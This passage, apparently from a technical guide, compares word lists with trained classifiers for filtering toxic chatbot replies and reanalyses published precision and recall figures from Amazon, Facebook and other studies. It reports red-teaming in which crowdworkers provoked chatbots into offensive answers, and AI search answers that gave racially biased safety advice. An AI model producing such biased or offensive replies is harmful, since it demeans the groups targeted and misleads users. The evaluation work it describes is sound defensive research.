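| Forum hosts' list | 64% | 20% |
| Forum hosts' list with stemming | 63% | 23% |
| Public list | 56% | 37% |
| Both lists | 52% | 39% |
| Public list with stemming | 53% | 40% |
| Public list or edit distance | 55% | 42% |
| Classifier | 84% | 42% |
| Classifier, public list or edit distance | 62% | 64% |
| Classifier and either public list or edit distance | 90% | 20% |

Even the better list missed 63% of the profane comments, and more than two in five of its flags were wrong. That precision seems low for lists of swear words. One likely reason is that the lists contain mild words the workers did not consider profane.

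The table also shows that adding the forum hosts' list to the public one caught roughly a dozen more of the approximately 600 profane comments but flagged about 40 more harmless ones, so the extra words were right perhaps a quarter of the time. Edit distance did better. It caught about 30 more profane comments than the public list alone and flagged about 30 more harmless ones, despite the dictionary exemption. It also beat stemming on both precision and recall.

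The classifier and the public list with edit distance both had 42% recall, but the classifier's precision was 84%, compared with 55% for the list. This was partly because the classifier was trained on other comments from the same site, while the lists came from elsewhere. Flagging a comment if the classifier, the list or edit distance flagged it raised recall to 64%, which still missed more than a third of the profanity. Flagging a comment only if the classifier agreed with the list or with edit distance gave 90% precision at 20% recall. At the same recall, the forum hosts' list had 64% precision.

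None of this shows in the accuracy figures: the list-based methods scored 90% or 91%, about the same as flagging nothing.

### What a list misses

Some of the misses come from spelling. Sood and colleagues note that people stretch words for emphasis, make mistakes, censor themselves or try to evade a filter, which produces too many variants to list. Su and colleagues collected as many spellings as they could, but newly invented ones were still the main source of error for two of their rules. Normalising and edit distance help, but someone deliberately disguising a word can keep trying until a version gets through. Each time the operator loosens the match, the number of false flags also rises.

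Misspelled and disguised words should be a smaller problem in a chatbot's replies than in users' comments, because language models mostly spell correctly. Disguised words are likely to appear mainly when a user asks for them or when the chatbot repeats a user's text. Sood and colleagues' figures may therefore overstate how much recall an output filter loses to odd spelling.

Spelling rules can't derive new slang from existing entries, so somebody has to notice each new insult and add it. Accepting words from the public is one way to keep up, and probably helps explain why the public list had nearly twice the recall of the forum hosts' list. Squire and Gazda point out that letting users add words increases false positives as well as correct detections. The hardest additions are ordinary words that have acquired an offensive meaning, because most replies containing them will still use the old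 meaning.

Other replies are toxic without containing any offensive word. Insults can be sarcastic remarks or put-downs, and hate speech doesn't have to include a slur. One tweet in Davidson and colleagues' data said that only Anglo-Saxon Protestants had a right to live in the United States and called everyone else "foreign filth". Their classifier labelled it neither hateful nor offensive.

A case from August 2026 is harder still. When people typed that they were alone with someone, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, gave different advice depending on who the other person was. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, tried "I'm alone with an African". The answer told users who were in danger or felt unsafe to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services.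 It added that being alone with another person was a concern only for someone who felt threatened, and suggested calling a trusted friend or relative.

Nothing in that wording is offensive, and it would be good advice for someone with a violent ex-partner at the door. It was racist because the user had mentioned an African but no danger. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) collected reports of similar searches. In those reports, a search about being alone with a Briton produced a suggestion to make tea, one about an Italian produced remarks about charm and animated conversation, and one about an Algerian produced a question about feeling "in danger" and a police number. On 20 August Google agreed that such results were "not what they should be", and by 26 August the same searches no longer produced them.

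No sensible word list could have caught this, because an entry for "call emergency services" would block some of the most important replies a chatbot gives. A classifier would need to take the user's message as input too, and detect that the message mentions a nationality but no threat.

A more direct test is to send the same message with different nationalities and compare the replies. The French technology site Next did this with Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. Hajdari reports that all three were more favourable to Western nationalities than to several African ones, to varying degrees. One attempt per group is not enough, because the results may vary between attempts. Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, got a harmful answer for "muslim" but not for "christian" or "hindu", while other people reported harmful answers for other religions.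 He suspects the results varied with place, time and user, and perhaps by chance.

### What lists do well

Word lists are good at preventing mistakes like the one Google made in February 2026, when it sent out a news alert about the BAFTA film awards with the N-word spelled out. TheWrap's *Google Apologizes for 'Sinners' News Alert That Included Spelled-Out Racial Slur* (2026) reports that Google apologised and said AI was not involved. The Daily Beast's *Google Apologizes After News Alert Spells Out N-Word* gives the company's explanation that its system had recognised a euphemism on several web pages and put the word itself into the alert, and that its safety filters "did not properly trigger". A list containing only that word would have stopped the alert if the alert had been checked against it.

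An exact match finds a listed word every time, regardless of the surrounding text. A classifier's score depends on that text, so a reply containing the same word can fall below the threshold. A list is therefore better for a few words that the operator never wants the chatbot to produce, even to explain what a slur means.

Lists are also fast, because looking up words takes far less computing than running a language model. An exact list can check a streamed reply as the model generates it. If the longest entry is three words, the filter needs to hold back only the last few words.

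When a user complains, the operator can see which entry caused the block and remove it within minutes. Correcting a classifier may mean collecting new examples and retraining it, which can change its scores for other replies. Sightengine, which sells moderation software, also describes lists as easy to set up and very quick to change. It recommends them for narrow jobs such as spotting competitors' names, but warns that an efficient detection tool is hard to build.

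A mistaken entry also takes effect quickly. Before turning on a new word, an operator can search recorded replies for it and read the matches, or use a setting like AWS's that reports matches without blocking them. A few days of reports would have shown AOL that people were using the word "breast" to discuss breast cancer.

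## Training a classifier and comparing it with the list

A word list that contains "bastard" flags both "You bastard" and "William the Bastard was Duke of Normandy". A classifier can tell them apart because it takes into account the rest of the sentence as well as the rude word. During training, a program uses labelled examples to calculate how much weight to give each word.

### How a classifier learns word weights

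Naive Bayes, one of the simplest methods, counts how many toxic and how many harmless examples contain each word. The ratio of the two counts measures how strongly the word indicates that a reply is toxic or harmless. The counts here are invented and assume 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless replies.

| Word | Toxic replies with it | Harmless replies with it | Ratio | Weight (natural logarithm of the ratio) |
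|---|---|---|---|---|
| bastard | 40 | 4 | 10 | +2.30 |
| you | 500 | 250 | 2 | +0.69 |
| William | 4 | 8 | 1/2 | −0.69 |
| Normandy | 1 | 5 | 1/5 | −1.61 |
| duke | 1 | 8 | 1/8 | −2.08 |

Words like "the" and "of" are about equally common in both groups, so their weights are close to zero. To score a reply, the program adds up the weights of its words. "You bastard" gets 2.30 + 0.69, or about 3.00, which means the odds that the reply is toxic are 20 to 1 and its score is 0.95. The sentence about William gets 2.30 − 0.69 − 1.61 − 2.08 = −2.08, which means odds of 1 to 8 and a score of 0.11. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks the insult and allows the sentence about William.

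A word that never occurred in a toxic example would have a ratio of zero, and a single such word would outweigh any number of insults. Programs usually prevent this by adding one to every count.

The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence. "Duke" and "Normandy" often occur together, so the second word adds little information, but the program counts it in full. Harmless words can therefore hide an insult. If a reply contains "you bastard" and mentions William, a duke and Normandy, the odds fall to 1 to 4 and the score to 0.20, though a word list would still catch the insult.

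Using n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring words, helps a little because "you bastard" then has a separate weight from "the bastard". However, most long runs are too rare in the training data for the program to learn a reliable weight.

A support vector machine, the type of classifier that Sood and colleagues compared with two profanity lists, sets all its weights together. The aim is to put toxic and harmless examples on opposite sides of a boundary, with as wide a gap as possible. If "duke" and "Normandy" nearly always appear together, they can share the weight that naive Bayes would give to each. Each reply's score is a distance from the boundary instead of a probability, but an operator can set a threshold on it in the same way.

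In *Do Characters Abuse More Than Words?*, Mehdad and Tetreault (2016) combined the two methods by giving a support vector machine the naive Bayes weights as its input. They tested it on nearly a million online comments, first with runs of one to five words and then with runs of one to five characters. Recall was 60% with words and 72% with characters, while precision was nearly the same, at 84% and 83%.

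Runs of characters help a classifier recognize disguised spellings. "B4stard" is a new word, but it still contains "stard". So do "mustard" and "custard", but a classifier trained on enough recipes can learn that "musta" and "custa" indicate harmless text. Mehdad and Tetreault expected a smaller benefit on sites with little moderation, where people have less reason to disguise their words. The same probably applies to a chatbot's replies.

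### What word embeddings and a BiLSTM add

An n-gram classifier trained on labelled examples that include "idiot" cannot recognise "moron" as an insult unless the examples include that word too. Word embeddings reduce this problem. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, often 300 of them, which a program learns from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. "Idiot" and "moron" occur in similar sentences, so their numbers are similar, and training that raises the score of one tends to raise the score of the other. However, opposites such as "love" and "hate" also occur in similar sentences, so their numbers can be similar too.

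A basic embedding gives a word the same numbers wherever it appears, so "bastard" has the same numbers in the insult and in the history lesson. To take the surrounding words into account, the classifier can use a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network), which processes the text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers called its state. At each word, small learned functions called gates control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new word to add. A second network does the same from the last word to the first, and a final layer turns the results into a score. The state after "you" differs from the state after "William the", so "bastard" can affect the score differently.

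*Detecting Sensitive Content in Spoken Language*, a 2019 study by Tripathi, Dhamodharaswamy and colleagues at Amazon, classes "should women be allowed to vote" as sensitive and "in what year have women been allowed to vote" as not sensitive, although the two questions share most of their words. A classifier that uses word pairs could learn to look for "should women", but it would miss the pair if a user put "in your opinion" between the two words. A BiLSTM can carry information about "should" past the added words.

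Tripathi and colleagues also used a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides a window of a few words along the text and keeps the strongest match for each pattern it has learned. This is similar to using n-grams, except that a pattern learned from "you idiot" can also match "you moron".

A simpler model can outperform a more elaborate one. Mehdad and Tetreault tested recurrent networks, the family that includes the BiLSTM, and the best of these had an F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.77 for the support vector machine with characters. Their method differed from a BiLSTM classifier, though. They trained one network to predict abusive text and another to predict clean text, then checked which gave the comment a higher probability. Neural networks are also harder to inspect. An operator can look up the weight of "bastard" in a naive Bayes classifier, but a BiLSTM has no single number for the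 word.

### A list of 800 words against classifiers

Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision*, compared a word list with several BiLSTM classifiers at Amazon. The list had more than 800 words, covering profanity, hate, sexual content and insults. The researchers had few labelled examples of the kind they needed, so they used the list to find training data on Reddit:

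1. They calculated what share of the words in each of more than 5,000 Reddit forums was on the list. In the worst forum it was 9.7%.
2. They treated 144 forums with a share above 1% as sensitive and 2,802 forums with a share below 0.2% as harmless. They trained a first BiLSTM on comments from both groups.
3. They trained a separate classifier on a public set of about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people had labelled.
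4. From the most sensitive forums, they took 7 million comments that the Wikipedia classifier scored above 0.8 and 3 million that contained a listed word. From the least sensitive forums, they took 10 million comments that scored below 0.3 and contained no listed word. They used these 20 million comments to train and check a second BiLSTM.

Nobody read the 20 million comments, so some of the labels must be wrong. The researchers also excluded every comment with a listed word from the harmless half, so the Reddit data gave the second BiLSTM no examples of those words labelled harmless. If "bastard" was on the list, the model could not have learned from this data that "William the Bastard" was acceptable. The method is therefore suited to finding toxic text that the list misses, but not to recognizing harmless text that the list blocks.

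The test set had 5,929 hand-labelled utterances from the Alexa Prize. Of these, 1,517 were sensitive, including "you're stupid" and "tell me something dirty", and 4,412 were not. Half of the utterances had four words or fewer. The counts below are approximations calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
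| Word list | 373 | 1,144 | 2 | 99.4% | 24.6% | 0.39 |
| BiLSTM trained on Twitter | 991 | 526 | 1,023 | 49.2% | 65.3% | 0.56 |
| BiLSTM trained on Wikipedia | 622 | 895 | 3 | 99.5% | 41.0% | 0.58 |
| First Reddit BiLSTM | 1,296 | 221 | 222 | 85.4% | 85.4% | 0.85 |
| Second Reddit BiLSTM | 1,396 | 121 | 153 | 90.1% | 92.0% | 0.91 |
| Second Reddit BiLSTM with Twitter and Wikipedia data added | 1,385 | 132 | 129 | 91.5% | 91.3% | 0.91 |

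The second Reddit BiLSTM, the best known of these models, caught 1,023 more sensitive utterances than the list and wrongly flagged about 150 more harmless ones. (The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent, since the model's 97.0% recall on harmless utterances implies 132 wrong flags, not 153.) That trade-off looks excellent on this test set because a quarter of the utterances were sensitive. If only 1% were, and the error rates stayed the same, the BiLSTM's precision would drop to about 21%, while the list's would be about 85%. The list's figure is very uncertain because it is based on only two wrong flags.

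The Wikipedia-trained BiLSTM makes a fairer comparison with the list because its precision was almost the same. Although it was trained on quite different text, it caught 622 sensitive utterances on this test to the list's 373, and it wrongly flagged one more harmless utterance than the list did. Khatri and colleagues don't report how many utterances the second Reddit BiLSTM would have caught with a threshold strict enough to match that precision.

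Both classifiers trained on public data did badly by other measures. The Wikipedia classifier missed 59% of the sensitive utterances. Its training comments were typically much longer than the test utterances, and probably few resembled "tell me something dirty". Half of the Twitter classifier's flags were wrong, and its accuracy of 73.9% was slightly below the 74.4% that a filter would get by flagging nothing.

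The Twitter model's training data probably explains this. Khatri and colleagues trained it on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, which all contained a term from the Hatebase list, so the data included hardly any ordinary conversation. The model's reported F1 was 87.1% on other tweets from the same collection, so a developer who tested it only on those would not have noticed the problem.

### The headline F1 and what the best model missed

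Khatri and colleagues' headline F1 for the second Reddit BiLSTM, 95.5%, appears to be an average of its scores for the two classes, weighted by class size. The model's F1 was 91.0% for toxic utterances and 97.1% for harmless ones, so the weighted average is (1,517 × 91.0% + 4,412 × 97.1%) / 5,929, or 95.5%. An operator who wants to know how well a filter finds toxic text should use the 91.0% figure.

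The published F1 scores may not be comparable. The 74.9% reported for the Twitter model matches a weighted average, but the 74.0% reported for the Wikipedia model matches the unweighted average of its two classes. The Wikipedia model's weighted average would be about 82%, so comparing the published scores makes it look worse than it should.

The paper also highlights an average recall of 95.5% over seven kinds of sensitive utterance, for the model with Twitter and Wikipedia data added. An average weighted by the size of each kind would equal the overall recall, which was only 91.3%. Counting the harmless utterances as another kind would raise the weighted average to 95.6%, which is probably close to what the researchers did. The paper gives no separate recall for insults, racism or profanity, so an operator can't tell which kinds the model tended to miss.

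Only the second Reddit BiLSTM caught "why don't you get a life you sicko". Both Reddit models caught "Z is the devil", where Z stands for a name the researchers removed. The list missed it, and adding "devil" to it would have produced the false positives described earlier. None of the models caught "You've done so well for someone with your education level." Each word is polite, and recognizing the insult depends on knowing what "for someone with" implies.

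The model also flagged "X is the capital of Y", with the names again removed. Khatri and colleagues count this as a success because the claim was politically contentious. An output filter could be wrong to flag it, since the same words might correctly answer a geography question. Their rule for sensitive text is broader than most operators' rules for toxic replies, and some of the model's extra recall comes from subjects that an operator may want the chatbot to discuss.

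### A million rules against three models on live traffic

Tripathi and colleagues tested their models on live traffic from a voice service, using several million utterances from each of two days. This avoids an unrealistically high share of sensitive text. Their rule was also broad, covering contentious geopolitics and opinions on religion as well as profanity, insults, sexual content, violence and hate speech.

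They had tried training on public data from Reddit and from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, but the models detected very little in several of these categories. So they collected about a thousand examples, three quarters of them sensitive, and turned them into templates. A program replaced names and key words to generate variations, so that "are you not allowed to tell the truth about" one politician became "are you not allowed to state the truth about" another. This produced nearly all of the 1,054,351 sensitive texts in the training data. Most of the 1,122,384 harmless texts were real utterances that three early models had all given low scores.

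For comparison, the researchers used the 1,054,351 sensitive texts as exact rules. They assumed, without measuring, that the rules' precision was 100%, because every rule was supposed to be a sensitive text. However, their quality checks aimed only to keep bad texts below 3%.

They did not measure recall, because finding the missed cases would have meant labelling a huge number of unflagged utterances. Sampling by score band would have reduced the work. They instead reported yield, which is the amount of text a model flags divided by the amount the rules flag. A model that flagged everything would have a very high yield, so they also estimated precision by labelling at least 1,100 flagged utterances for each model. Multiplying yield by precision gives the number of true cases a model found for each one the rules found.

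| Method | Precision, days 1 and 2 | Yield, days 1 and 2 | True cases for each one the rules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | 100% (assumed) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Logistic regression | 98.5% and 95.8% | 1.92 and 1.98 | 1.9 and 1.9 |
| BiLSTM | 97.5% and 97.1% | 4.27 and 4.43 | 4.2 and 4.3 |
| CNN | 95.8% and 94.5% | 5.90 and 6.10 | 5.7 and 5.8 |

Logistic regression is another way of learning weights for n-grams, in this case runs of up to four words. Although Tripathi and colleagues could not measure recall, their figures put an upper limit on it:

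- Suppose the rules found N true cases on the first day.
- The CNN flagged 5.90N utterances, of which 95.8% were correct, so it found about 5.65N true cases.
- The traffic therefore contained at least 5.65N true cases.
- The rules' recall was at most N / 5.65N, or 17.7%.

On the second day, the more than one million rules caught at most 17.3% of the sensitive utterances. By the same reasoning, recall is at most about 33% for logistic regression and about 75% for the BiLSTM. True recall could be much lower in all three cases, because nobody knows how many sensitive utterances the CNN missed.

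The 18% limit on the rules' recall may be too low, because the researchers left some flagged utterances out when calculating precision. These were unintelligible or only borderline offensive, such as "sing and dance men are better than women", and the researchers don't say how many there were. If these utterances made up a fifth of the CNN's flags and none counted as a true case, the limit would rise to 22%.

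The result is also weaker evidence about ordinary word lists than the number of rules might suggest, because each rule was a whole utterance. A rule for "you are an idiot" would miss "you are such an idiot", while a list with the single word "idiot" would catch both. The result does show that exact sentences generalise badly, even in enormous numbers. The comparison between models is more useful. The BiLSTM and the CNN found two to three times as many true cases as an n-gram classifier, with similar precision.

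The two neural networks strike different balances between precision and recall. The CNN flagged about 40% more utterances than the BiLSTM, and roughly nine in ten of the additional flags were correct. Many operators would accept that tradeoff, but Tripathi and colleagues gave priority to precision. They argue that when sensitive utterances are rare, wrongly treating a harmless remark as an insult damages the conversation more than missing a real one. Khatri and colleagues, by contrast, describe recall as "a very important metric".

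The two studies used the same BiLSTM design with different training data. Together they suggest that such a model can keep its precision above 97% on live traffic if the operator sets a strict threshold, but that it then misses at least a quarter of the sensitive text. The BiLSTM and the CNN each took up 62 megabytes of storage, compared with 80 for the rules and 302 for logistic regression.

### What remained in chatbots' own replies

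Both Amazon studies tested what users said to the system, but an output filter has to judge the system's replies. These are usually longer than four words, and they may be offensive because of the question they answer. Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook examined chatbot replies in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), mainly using the company's chatbot BlenderBot. A revised version of the study appeared as *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021).

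The researchers paid workers to talk to several chatbots and try to make them say something offensive. This produced 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and a third of those came from the chatbots. At first many workers swore at the chatbot, which existing classifiers caught easily. The researchers then told them to ask open questions about sensitive subjects. After that, the workers' messages became less offensive, while the chatbots' replies became more offensive. Overall, chatbots gave an offensive reply to about a third of offensive messages and to 12.9% of inoffensive ones.

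These conversations were much harder for classifiers than earlier test sets. Xu and colleagues used transformers, the type of neural network behind current chatbots. One of their classifiers had an F1 of 95.1% on a standard set of messages written by people, but only 60.7% on the new conversations, counting both users' and chatbots' messages. Adding some of the new conversations to the training data raised this to 80.8%. A version given only the latest message reached 78.3%, so most of the improvement came from training on this kind of conversation rather than from including the earlier messages.

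To test the classifiers as filters, Xu and colleagues took 180 conversations kept out of the training data and had BlenderBot write the next reply. If the classifier flagged either the conversation so far or the reply, the system changed the subject with a stock line such as "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" People then estimated what share of the population would find the result offensive. The last column shows how often the stock line appeared when people chatted with the system normally.

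| Filter | Acceptable | Offensive to under 10% of people | Offensive to 10–50% | Offensive to over 50% | Stock lines in normal chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 18.3% | 14.4% | 12.2% | – |
| Classifier from 2019 | 78.2% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| New classifier | 87.2% | 5.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| New classifier also trained on the provoked conversations | 94.4% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

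Without a filter, 81 of the 180 replies were offensive to some degree. The best of these classifiers cut that number to 10, only one of which would have offended most people. It also interrupted normal conversations least often, so better training data reduced both kinds of error.

These figures are for the whole system, including the check on the user's message, so they don't give the recall of a filter that reads only the reply. The best classifier also had an advantage because its training conversations came from the same project as the test. With only 10 offensive replies in 180, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. Xu and colleagues have published the test conversations and the trained classifier, so other developers can repeat the test with their own chatbots.

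Filtering was easier when the user's messages were openly toxic instead of cunning. The researchers used 180 comments from the Wikipedia set as the user's messages. BlenderBot's replies were acceptable 67.8% of the time without a filter and about 98% with any of the four classifiers, including the one from 2019. An operator who tested only with openly toxic messages would have found almost no difference between the classifiers.

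### Which offensive replies got through

The replies that got past the best classifier were mostly mild, and the examples that Xu and colleagues print contain no rude words. When a user asked, "If no one could see, would you kill another person?", BlenderBot answered that it was a tough question and that it did not know if it could do it. Asked about its least favourite country, it said that it lived in the United States and hated it there. Xu and colleagues do not break down the replies that got past the classifier by category. They do so only for the offensive language that the workers used, which was mostly hate speech, personal attacks and offensive remarks without profanity.

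A word list would have been little help with replies like these. Xu and colleagues had several unfiltered chatbots continue conversations from Reddit, then counted the replies that contained a listed word and those that an existing toxicity classifier flagged.

| Chatbot or language model | Replies with a listed word | Replies the classifier flagged | Most the list could have caught of the flagged replies |
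|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.7% | 8.0% | 71% |
| BlenderBot | 1.7% | 10.0% | 17% |
| DialoGPT | 0.1% | 21.4% | 0.5% |

The last column assumes that the classifier flagged every reply with a listed word, so the true shares may be lower. Nobody checked the classifier's flags by hand, and some will have been wrong. Even so, the differences between the chatbots are large. GPT-2's training data had not been screened for offensive language, while DialoGPT's developers had removed offensive Reddit forums from theirs. DialoGPT's replies hardly ever contained swear words, but the classifier flagged them more often than those of the other two chatbots. A list's recall therefore depends heavily on the chatbot, and it may be lowest for one that has learned to avoid rude words but still expresses rude opinions.

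The researchers also tried blocking BlenderBot from using listed words while it composed its replies. The share of replies that the classifier flagged fell from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and to 7.9% with another. The researchers concluded that the chatbot could still produce offensive replies "composed entirely of safe words" and dropped the method.

They had more success with a second classifier that detected sensitive subjects: politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships. Adding it to the best filter raised the share of acceptable replies in the provoked conversations from 94.4% to 96.6%. But it also raised the share of replies that changed the subject in normal conversations from 0.3% to 4.8%. That may be tolerable for a chatbot meant for idle conversation, but a general assistant that changed the subject whenever someone asked about medicine or an election would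 fail at much of its job.

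## What accuracy at a stated recall means: the 2017 Alexa Prize figures

Amazon faced the same problem three years before the Facebook study, when it let the public chat with 15 university-built chatbots through Alexa. Its researchers published results for classifiers that detect profane, racially offensive and insulting replies. Each result gives an "accuracy" and a recall, but the researchers don't define accuracy. Depending on the definition, a profanity filter with the published figures could be right about 97% of the replies it flags or fewer than a quarter of them.

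### What Amazon reported

The chatbots in the first Alexa Prize held more than 40,000 hours of conversation between May and November 2017. Ram and colleagues describe a monitoring system that at first checked the replies against a word list. When it found a profane or offensive reply, Amazon took the chatbot offline, normally for at least six hours, and told the team to fix the problem. A false flag could therefore take a chatbot offline for hours without good reason. The researchers say such incidents stayed rare, but their count would leave out any toxic replies the word list missed, so the true number may have been higher.

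They also looked for a better method. Keyword and pattern matching had poor precision with a broad list and poor recall with a carefully curated one. They then trained support vector machines and Bayesian classifiers, the family that includes naive Bayes, on n-grams from labelled text. These were the best results:

| Kind of reply | "Accuracy" | Recall | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profane | over 97% | 90% | 10% |
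| Racially offensive | 96% | 70% | 30% |
| Insulting | 93% | 40% | 60% |

By then the researchers had added a sixth kind of toxic reply, insults, to the five listed earlier. They give no results for sexual content, other hate speech or violence, but those results were probably worse.

They don't give the size of the test set either. If it held 100 insults, the 40% recall would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. They also don't say whether the test text came from users or chatbots, or how they set the thresholds. They tried various classifiers, and if they used the same test set to pick the best ones and to produce the figures, the figures are too high. They publish no precision or recall for the word lists, so nobody can check how much better the classifiers were.

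The most serious gaps are the definition of accuracy and the base rate, meaning the share of the test set that was profane, racially offensive or insulting. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) reports that very few papers discuss the base rate, although readers need it to judge whether a method is usable.

### If accuracy is the share of all replies judged correctly

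This is the usual meaning, and it limits how high the base rate can be. In what follows, A is the accuracy, R is the recall and b is the base rate. b includes only the kind of reply that the classifier looks for, so a racist remark without swearing counts as harmless for the profanity classifier.

- Mistakes of both kinds make up 1 − A of the test set.
- Missed replies make up b(1 − R).
- The remaining mistakes are false flags, which make up (1 − A) − b(1 − R).
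- This can't be less than zero, so b is at most (1 − A) / (1 − R).

Under this reading, profanity could have made up at most 0.03 / 0.10, or 30%, of the test set. The maximum is 13.3% for racially offensive replies and 11.7% for insults, so none of the three kinds could have made up half of the test set. If half the replies had been insults, a classifier that missed 60% of them would have got 30% of the test set wrong even if it flagged no harmless replies, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 70%.

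The same steps give the precision:

**precision = bR / (bR + (1 − A) − b(1 − R))**

The confusion table at the start had an accuracy of 97%, a recall of 80% and a base rate of 5%. The formula gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.03 − 0.01), or 66.7%, which matches. For Amazon's three classifiers, it gives these values:

| Base rate in the test set | Precision, profanity | Precision, racially offensive | Precision, insults |
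|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 16% | 6% |
| 2% | 39% | 29% | 12% |
| 5% | 64% | 58% | 33% |
| 10% | 82% | 88% | 80% |
| 20% | 95% | impossible | impossible |

The profanity figures are minimums, because Amazon reported an accuracy of *over* 97%. At 98%, precision in the first row would be 32% instead of 24%. Rounding also matters when accuracy is close to the highest value possible at the stated recall. The published 93% could be rounded from anything between 92.5% and 93.5%, and with 10% insults, that range corresponds to a precision of 73% to 89%.

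In the 10% row, the classifier for racially offensive replies has higher precision than the profanity classifier, despite its lower accuracy and recall. It misclassifies 4% of the test set, with 3% misses and only 1% false flags. The profanity classifier makes fewer mistakes, but it wrongly flags 2% of the test set.

If 5% of the test set were insults, only a third of the insult classifier's flags would be correct, and the classifier would be less accurate than flagging nothing, which would be 95% accurate. A classifier is more accurate than no filter only if more than half of its flags are correct, because each correct flag removes one mistake and each false flag adds one. Amazon's classifiers meet that condition only if the test set was more than 7% insults, more than 4% racially offensive replies and more than 3% profanity. The profanity threshold would be somewhat lower if that classifier's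 accuracy was well over 97%.

A large public collection of comments gives some idea of whether that is likely. *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (van Aken, Risch and colleagues, 2018) used 223,549 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. About 5.4% were obscene, 5.1% were insults and 0.9% were "identity hate", the nearest category to racially offensive text. If Amazon's test set had the same mix, the precision of its classifiers would have been about 67% for profanity, 15% for racially offensive replies and 34% for insults.

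### If accuracy means precision

The researchers may instead have written "accuracy" when they meant precision. Each result would then be one point on that classifier's precision-recall curve and would set no upper limit on the base rate. The F1 scores would be 0.93 for profanity, 0.81 for racially offensive replies and 0.56 for insults.

Even so, an operator couldn't count on 97% precision in live use. Williams's relation between precision and the ratio of toxic to harmless text implies that the odds of a flag being correct are proportional to that ratio. At 97% precision, about 32 flags are correct for each false one. If half the test set was profane but only one live reply in 100 is, the ratio falls from 1 to 1 in the test set to 1 to 99 in live use, and the odds fall to about one correct flag for every three false ones.

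The next table gives the profanity classifier's precision on live traffic where 1% of replies are profane, assuming its recall and false-positive rate are the same as in the test.

| Share of the test set that was profane | Live precision if 97% is the share judged correctly | Live precision if 97% is precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | impossible | 25% |
| 10% | 29% | 75% |
| 1% | 24% | 97% |

An operator who took Amazon's result at face value might have expected three false flags in every hundred, and could have got 76.

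The wording suggests that "accuracy" here means precision. Ram and colleagues had just compared broad and curated lists by precision and recall, and recall is more often quoted with precision than with accuracy. Risch and Krestel, in *Toxic Comment Detection in Online Discussions*, note that studies in this field avoid accuracy because the classes are so unequal in size. The figures also fit precision, since setting each threshold to keep false flags rare would have produced three similar precisions and three very different recalls. But they could also be accuracies, which stay high for any cautious filter when toxic replies are rare.

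There is also evidence that "accuracy" has its ordinary meaning here. Just before these results, Ram and colleagues report 82.4% accuracy for a program that sorted conversations into 26 topics, and that figure can hardly be precision. Several of the same researchers worked on the 2018 study by Khatri and colleagues, which reports accuracy separately from precision and recall.

The ceilings don't settle what "accuracy" means here. In Khatri and colleagues' test set of competition utterances, 25.6% were sensitive, but that share covers seven labels, so insults alone could easily have been below 11.7%. Precision is probably the better guess, but it would be unwise to base a decision on it.

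### Why recall falls from profanity to insults

Recall means the same thing under both readings of "accuracy", so its fall from 90% to 70% to 40% doesn't depend on which one the researchers used. A stricter threshold for insults could explain some of the fall, but there are good reasons to expect insults to be harder to detect.

One word is enough to make a reply profane. In Risch and Krestel's example, "That guideline is bullshit and should be ignored", a program needs to find only the swear word. They conclude that simple lists can detect profanity, although users may disguise the words. An insult also needs a target. *Hate, Obscenity, and Insults* (2021), a study of YouTube comments, treats socially offensive words as obscene and counts them as an insult when they are aimed at somebody. An n-gram classifier can easily learn "you idiot", but it has more trouble when the target and the offensive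 word are far apart.

Many insults contain no offensive word. One of van Aken and colleagues' examples is "she looks like a horse". Every word in it is common in harmless text, so a naive Bayes classifier would give each one a weight near zero. It could give the whole phrase a high weight, but only if the phrase occurred often enough in the training data, and there are many other animals and objects to compare people to.

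*Understanding Abuse* (2017) calls this kind of abuse implicit, as opposed to explicit abuse such as slurs. In *Implicitly Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder say that the detection of implicit abuse "is not working well" and argue that existing datasets make it hard to learn. Profanity is explicit almost by definition, while insults can be explicit or implicit.

Racially offensive replies fall between the two, because some contain slurs and others rely on stereotypes. The tweets that Davidson and colleagues' classifier scored highest for hate speech tended to contain several racial or homophobic slurs. The classifier was less reliable on rarer kinds of hate. It missed a tweet that called for Chinatown to be bulldozed, even though it contained an anti-Asian slur. That slur is also an ordinary English word, which may have made it harder to learn.

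Van Aken and colleagues combined several classifiers and examined the mistakes that remained. On the Wikipedia comments, the combination missed 1,794 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 1,581 others. The researchers read 200 of each. Half of the missed comments in the sample contained no common swear word or hate word. About a fifth included a rhetorical or suggestive question, such as "have you no brain?!?!", and 16% used a metaphor or comparison. Of the wrongly flagged comments, 60% contained swear words, including one in which the writer was apologising and used the swear word about himself.

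These percentages cover all toxic comments, not only insults, and they describe the mistakes rather than the recall for each kind of comment. They still support the explanation that the classifiers relied heavily on offensive words.

Better models alone would probably not have closed the gap in 2018. Averaged over the six Wikipedia categories, logistic regression on character n-grams had an F1 of 0.776, the best single neural network 0.783, and the combination 0.791. Amazon's neural networks did much better than its word list soon afterwards, but they had millions of new training examples.

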